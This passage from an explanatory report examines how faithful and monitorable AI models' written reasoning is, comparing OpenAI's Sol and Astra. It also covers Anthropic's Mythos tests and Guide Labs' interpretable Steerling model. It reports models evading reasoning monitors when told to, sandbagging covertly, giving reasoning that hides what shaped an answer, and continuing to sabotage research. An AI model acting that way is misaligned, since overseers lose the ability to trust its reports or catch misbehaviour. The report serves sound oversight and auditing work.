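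Even the drop in the third row may have little to do with size. When Yeo and colleagues used a simpler rule to choose among the largest model's ten reasoning chains, the share of changed answers rose from 61.24% to 70.83%. This change made as much difference as a tenfold change in parameters. The method also asks the model to rate its own reasoning, and the researchers suggest that the largest model may have done well partly because it was better at this.

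The studies of self-explanations described earlier, in which models named the words that mattered or wrote counterfactuals, generally found that larger models gave more faithful explanations. The models gave those explanations on request, whereas the mistake test examines reasoning that the model may not need to reach its answer. A larger model could easily be better at describing an influence when asked and less dependent on writing it down while it works. If so, the two sets of results don't conflict, but a firm that keeps only the written reasoning has the kind of explanation that explains less as models become more capable.

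### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its earlier models. In the main tests, nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. Astra carried out tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done. The monitor was given only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

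The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text when it saw only the reasoning. It also generally did worse on Astra when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions and answers, although OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to quirks of the tests.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and more often omitted the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed in three of the test environments.

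The gap stayed open in two other tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that came with a patient's opinion. Information the researchers had planted shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of that information. An auditor would find this very hard to spot, because the text is complete, sensible and relevant. Oddly, in the patient-opinion test Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted information more often than Sol's did, and a reader could have learned more from Astra's answers than from its reasoning.

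AISI found that Astra's original reasoning was generally understandable, but that it was more compressed than that of earlier models and more often contained unclear phrases. It also found preliminary evidence that the text becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

### Control over the reasoning

Other tests measure abilities that could make monitoring fail. In one, a model must answer a question while obeying an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either, so a low score is reassuring. Another test measures the model's time horizon without written reasoning, which is how long people take to solve the problems that the model gets right 50% of the time when it must answer immediately.

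| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the instruction, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed the instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on competition mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate mistakes detected from the reasoning, when told to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

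The figure in the third row is the most striking and the least certain. AISI warns that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate the figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a similar outside estimate, had too few benchmarks with long problems, so it assumed that Astra would score zero on imaginary problems lasting 2 to 96 hours. That assumption is reasonable, but it shows how much such figures depend on the choice of tasks.

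The last row concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Actions alone rarely reveal it, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model failed or pretended to fail. The model's written reasoning used to be the best way to tell the difference. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

When misbehaviour was more conspicuous, monitors that also saw the model's actions performed much better. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read its reasoning caught every attack when Astra had no warning, but caught fewer when Astra was told that the monitor would read its reasoning. A monitor that saw everything still caught every attack after the warning.

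In a coding test, Astra became less monitorable when asked to, but it seemed unable to become more monitorable on request. A firm probably can't fix the problem by adding "be open about your reasoning" to the prompt.

### OpenAI's qualifications

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The most alarming numbers do come from those tests, but the model also wrote shorter, less informative reasoning without being asked to.

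OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved overall. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but some of the difference could come from monitors missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

Astra doesn't seem able to hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Researchers asked it to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while doing software work. They chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't just give the answer. A monitor that saw everything always detected the extra work. This monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, an advantage that a monitor in real use wouldn't have. Still, the test suggests that the risk lies mainly in what Astra can do with little or no writing.

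OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are well behaved. The system card doesn't give the limit.

### The dispute over architecture

In a standard language model, each token passes through every layer once. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, each token passes through some of the layers several times. The model can therefore do more computation before writing each token without having more parameters. This extra computation happens in the activations, so people reading the text cannot see it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra, and that safety experts feared people would lose the ability to monitor the reasoning of AI agents sooner as a result.

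OpenAI denies that architectural changes caused the drop in Astra's monitorability, but accounts differ on how broad that denial is. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* presents the company as confident that architecture did not cause the shift as a whole. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, took a similar view and attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence. In the system card, OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that it is "quite confident" architectural changes do not explain Astra's increased *control* over its reasoning.

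That leaves open whether recurrent depth helped Astra solve more problems without writing anything. The card also reports that this ability and control over the reasoning rose together, so the two are hard to separate. But an ordinary model with more layers also does more unseen computation per token, and people don't usually describe that as hiding its reasoning. In an article on looped transformers, Raschka also leaves open whether they have anything to do with hidden reasoning.

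Settling this would require training two models that differ only in the looping and running the same tests on both. Only OpenAI could do this for Astra, and its account of monitorability doesn't describe such a comparison. Until someone publishes one, architecture remains a possible contributor, with little direct evidence either way.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic has also found signs of a gap between reasoning and behaviour. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. Researchers started the model partway through a task in which it appeared to have already taken small steps to compromise a piece of research. It continued to compromise the research in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models continued, Mythos Preview's outputs were much more likely than the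 other models' to be inconsistent with its written reasoning. This comparison is based on the small share of runs in which the models continued, in a situation the researchers had set up, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the current models communicate more clearly than their predecessors. Clearer writing helps customers, but it is not evidence that the models' written reasoning is more faithful. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was still worried that it could become less faithful, and gave models' growing ability to think without words as a reason to work on reading activations.

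### Size, capability or training

Model size is the least supported explanation. Older comparisons across model sizes disagree, and OpenAI does not disclose how many parameters Sol and Astra have, so nobody outside the company can say whether Astra is larger or whether that matters.

There is better evidence that training is a cause. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and that this had not happened with previous models. A model's size and architecture don't change during that stage, so they can't explain the increase on their own, though a particular architecture might help training produce it.

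Training could make written reasoning explain less by grading the reasoning itself. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good will learn to write it. Developers try to avoid this. Anthropic (2025) said in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the model's reasoning, although it has since done so by accident with some Claude models. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra faced no significant pressure of this kind, and it is still looking for the cause.

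Most of the results fit the explanation that Astra writes less because it is more capable and needs to write less. This would explain why the gap closed in several tests where Astra did write at length, and why it failed to conceal mathematics that it couldn't do without writing it out. It doesn't explain the results for health questions and destructive actions, where longer reasoning still left out what had influenced the answer. Capability is also hard to separate from training, because much of it comes from training.

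If capability is the main cause of the decline, the decline should appear first in easy work. Many commercial tasks, such as checking an expense claim against a policy, are easy for a model that can solve half-hour mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. A more capable model may write almost no reasoning for those tasks, even though its written reasoning on a difficult legal question remains informative. This is a prediction, because none of these tests examined ordinary office work.

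### Reasoning as an audit record

A firm may want to keep a model's reasoning so that it can later show why it rejected a claim or made a payment. It should first find out whether the supplier provides summaries, which shorten the reasoning and may leave some of it missing. It should also check a sample of long tasks for gaps before relying on the archive.

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build in logging, but a log of inputs, tool calls, outputs and model versions can show what a system did even if the model wrote no reasoning. The requirement is therefore a weaker reason than The Stack suggests for thinking that lower monitorability may deter organisations in the EU. The GDPR and Regulation B pose a harder problem because they require a company's real reasons, which a stored paragraph of reasoning may not contain.

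Written reasoning is better evidence that an agent did something wrong than that it didn't. If an agent wrote that it was skipping a required check, an investigator has a very good lead. According to OpenAI, monitoring such text would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in. An investigator learns much less from reasoning that mentions nothing wrong, and less from Astra's than from Sol's.

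A firm can measure how often a model's written reasoning omits something that affected its decision. Suppose a bank takes 200 past loan files and adds a remark from a branch manager who expects the applicant to be refused. The model's recommendation changes in 40 files, and its reasoning mentions the remark in 26 of them. In the other 14, or 35% of the 40, the reasoning would mislead an auditor about why the recommendation changed. The bank should run each version several times, because answers vary by chance. It also needs enough files in which the remark makes a difference. OpenAI doesn't report a result of this type if fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

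The firm has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. The move from Sol to Astra changed how much the reasoning revealed, and an auditor comparing logs from before and after might conclude that the decisions had become simpler when only the model had changed. Setting the model to reason for longer usually makes the text more informative but raises the price per decision, which may be worth paying when the firm will have to defend the outcome.

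## Language models designed to be interpretable

Attribution scores, learned features and written reasoning are attempts to explain models trained mainly to give good answers. Developers can instead build the explanation into the model, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

The usual objection to readable models is that they can be less accurate, and this is a more serious problem for language. A scorecard can give points for each named field on a credit form, but it can't give a fixed value to each word in a contract, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, say that no readable design is known for large language models. They are applying a strict standard, which requires explicit logic that is simple enough for a person to follow.

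Guide Labs, a start-up co-founded by the machine-learning researcher Julius Adebayo, uses a looser standard. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model with eight billion parameters as the first inherently interpretable language model. The company uses "inherently interpretable" to mean that the model computes each output partly from named concepts, and that anyone can calculate their effect. It doesn't claim that people can understand the whole network. A user can read the last step of the calculation but not the 32 layers before it.

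### How a concept module works

To build a vocabulary of concepts, Guide Labs first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped and merged the tags into 33,732 labels. Most are topics, such as "Marine Sea Life", and about 80 describe tone. A smaller model then applied the labels to the training text.

The concept module sits between the network's last layer and the step that scores possible tokens. For each position in the text, it works like this:

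1. The network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$, as an ordinary language model would.
2. A small network estimates how strongly each named concept is present, as a number $k_i$ between 0 and 1.
3. Another small network does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learned without labels. Call these strengths $u_j$.
4. Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The module multiplies each list by the concept's strength and adds up the results, using only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones.
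5. Whatever is left of $h$ is the residual, $\varepsilon$, which bypasses the concepts.

$$h = \sum_i k_iK_i + \sum_j u_jU_j + \varepsilon$$

The model scores a possible token $y$ by multiplying $h$ by that token's own list of weights, $W_y$, so the score splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y) + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose the model is writing about lions and gives the word "savannah" a score of 8.4:

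| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Named concept: wildlife | 2.0 |
| Named concept: African geography | 1.0 |
| All unnamed concepts | 4.5 |
| Residual | 0.9 |

Here, 89% of the score comes from concepts, but only 36% comes from concepts with names. The 89% roughly matches the average for the version of Steerling that follows instructions. Guide Labs' measure doesn't separate named concepts from unnamed ones, so the share that a user can read could be much smaller than 89%.

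The split is exact partly because Guide Labs defines the residual as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up to $h$ even if the concepts were meaningless. The concepts get their meaning from training, during which Guide Labs sometimes deleted the residual and sometimes replaced the model's estimates of the named concepts with the labels, so the model had to learn to predict text from the concepts.

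Guide Labs also tried removing the residual completely, in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Every prediction then passed through the concepts, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, fell from 36% to about 31%. The company kept the residual. For this design, at least, the objection that full readability reduces accuracy was correct.

A named concept can also carry information that its name leaves out. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The module would calculate the concept's effect correctly, but the name would still mislead a compliance officer checking for discrimination.

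A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, tentatively suggests that the model could appear interpretable without its named concepts having any effect on its decisions. The module adds the concepts into the final scores, but the earlier layers may already have determined the answer in ways that the concepts describe poorly.

### Inspecting and changing a concept

To explain a passage, the software adds up each concept's contributions to the tokens in it and lists the largest. To amplify a concept $c$, it adds the concept's direction to the network's activations in the later layers:

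$$h \rightarrow h + \gamma\,\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c\rVert}$$

A larger $\gamma$ has a stronger effect, and a negative one suppresses the concept. For suppression, the software also lowers the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely. It leaves the scores of other tokens unchanged because simple subtraction had side effects. For instance, subtracting a concept about publishing promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

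Guide Labs tested amplification on 72 random concepts and had a language model score the results from 0 to 2. After the first stage of training, amplifying a concept made it more prominent than describing it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to amplification, and the scores rose to 1.25 for prominence and 1.06 for quality. The later test didn't include prompting, so prompting is still worth trying first if a firm only wants an assistant to talk more about a subject.

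Steerling also retrieves similar passages from its training data. MIT News quotes a TechCrunch report that every token "can be traced back to its origins" in that data. Guide Labs' technical paper claims only that the passages resemble the output, and says this does not establish that they caused it. Removing those passages and retraining the model might not change the output.

### Four measures of interpretability

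In August 2026, Guide Labs reported that its models become easier to understand as they grow. It compared two kinds of network. One was autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the next token, like most language models. The other used diffusion, which fills in hidden tokens in any order within a block of 64, as Steerling does. Guide Labs trained both kinds with and without a concept module, then measured four properties of the models that had one:

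| Measure | What it measures | Better | Steerling, base version | Steerling, instruction version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in detecting which named concepts a passage contains | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | How much the named and unnamed parts of $h$ vary together | Lower | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the token scores that comes from named and unnamed concepts | Higher | 0.876 | 0.893 |
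| Known concept alignment | A language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a concept promotes fit its name | Higher | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept contribution uses absolute values, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. If $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ are the named and unnamed parts of $h$, it is

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

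averaged over many predictions.

All four measures improved with training compute for both kinds of network. Guide Labs describes the compute range as three orders of magnitude, but the largest compute budget for its smaller concept models was only about 31 times the smallest. Steerling used nearly 250 times as much compute as the largest of those budgets, so it is the only evidence for the upper part of the range.

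The improvement depended on more than model size. With compute held fixed, larger models did better on concept loss and independence, while alignment improved mainly with more training text. Phasing out the correct labels during training affected alignment more than a large increase in scale did. The 1.5-billion-parameter test model scored about 3.7 on alignment with the usual settings and about 2.6 when Guide Labs phased out the labels. Steerling, with over five times the parameters and at least 45 times the training text, scored 3.77.

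Trends in the smaller models predicted Steerling's results fairly well for three of the four measures. On the fourth, independence, whether Steerling did better than predicted depends on the formula. It scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone but worse than the 0.62 predicted from parameters and training text separately. The second formula had fitted the smaller models better.

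### Whether the measures capture understanding

Guide Labs defined all four measures, and three of them closely match goals it had trained the models to meet. Improvement on those three shows that the training worked, but not that people understand the model.

Concept loss is especially hard to interpret because nearly all the concepts are absent from any one passage. Suppose a passage has eight of the 33,732 labels. A model that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0022, almost as good as Steerling's rounded loss of 0.002.

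Alignment is closer to what a user would care about, but the language model that judged it, Mistral Small 3.1, had also named the concepts. The model might accept a name that would confuse a loan officer.

Guide Labs tested its concept names on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names, and found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The company's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for deliberately wrong ones.

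This is good evidence that the names suit the words found in labelled passages. But the annotators didn't see Steerling's explanations, so it doesn't show whether the explanations help people predict an answer, find a mistake or decide whether to trust the model. In the experiments with apartment prices, people struggled with just eight multipliers, which is a reason to test whether a list of up to 160 active concepts helps.

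The measures also can't compare Steerling with an ordinary model, because an ordinary model has no concept module to score. Recent studies suggest that neurons in ordinary models are easier to interpret than researchers had thought, so Steerling's advantage may be smaller than its design implies. A fair comparison would have people do the same debugging task on both models, using the best tools available for each.

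### The cost in capability

Guide Labs says that the concept module causes a small, fixed offset in how performance improves with compute, rather than a penalty that grows. It fitted the lowest loss (error in predicting text) that each kind of model reached with compute $C$ to the formula

$$L(C) = aC^{\alpha}$$

Adding the module changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for the autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. A lower $\alpha$ means that loss falls faster, so the formula, taken literally, implies that models with the module eventually overtake those without it. Guide Labs instead attributes the difference in $\alpha$ to its smallest models, in which the module took up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling.

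The results therefore give some reason to think that the performance loss doesn't grow with model size, but they don't show how large it is at eight billion parameters. Measuring it would require training a copy of Steerling without the module, which Guide Labs doesn't report doing.

It did predict Steerling's loss from the smaller concept models, using a more flexible formula. The predicted loss was 2.61 nats and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats means that Steerling gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability than expected. The prediction is useful for planning a larger concept model, but it doesn't compare concept models with other kinds of models.

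The comparison with ordinary models of similar size uses average benchmark scores:

| Model | Base version, seven benchmarks | Instruction version, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling scores about 11% below the average of the other models, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. The instruction version, which customers would use, scores about 26% below. Part of the gap comes from training compute, since the other models used 2 to 16 times as much. But those models all date from 2025 or earlier, and a firm choosing a model now would have stronger alternatives.

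Steerling is also much smaller than the largest models, with about a two-hundredth of the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs calculates that the module would add less than 1% to a frontier model's parameters if the vocabulary stayed the same. But a larger model would store more knowledge, and with a fixed vocabulary it might rely more on unnamed concepts.

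Small tests also failed to reveal problems that appeared in Steerling's training. In the final third of the main training run, the named and unnamed concepts began to overlap much more. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had been falling since about the midpoint of the run. Guide Labs partly blamed both problems on a training schedule that had looked fine in a smaller model. Further training raised the MMLU score by 17 percentage points but reduced the measure of overlap by only 19%, and the overlap increased again when Guide Labs taught the model to follow instructions.

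### The Clarity platform

Guide Labs offers Steerling through Clarity, a chatbot it launched in June 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes the chatbot as an invitation-only research preview. Users can click on part of an answer to see its main concepts and similar training passages, or search for a concept to amplify or suppress. At launch, Clarity did not yet show which parts of the prompt had influenced an answer.

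Guide Labs says it works with companies that want interpretable AI for their own fields, but its launch post names no customers. Its home page, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, lists investors but no customers. Clarity is therefore evidence that a company is trying to sell this kind of model, but not that businesses rely on one.

The launch examples also show how limited topic-based explanations can be. When a user asks about the animals of Africa, Clarity lists "Wildlife" as a concept behind the answer, which is sensible but easy to guess. If a bank asked Steerling to assess a loan, a concept such as "consumer credit" would be just as accurate, but a rejected applicant would not learn from it why they were refused.

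In another example, Steerling describes a computer scientist in male terms. When Plant and Guo suppress the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral, and they conclude that a company can be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. An employer should not rely on that conclusion, because a model can avoid gendered words and still rank women lower. To check for this, the employer would need to submit matched CVs that differ only in signs of gender and compare the rankings.
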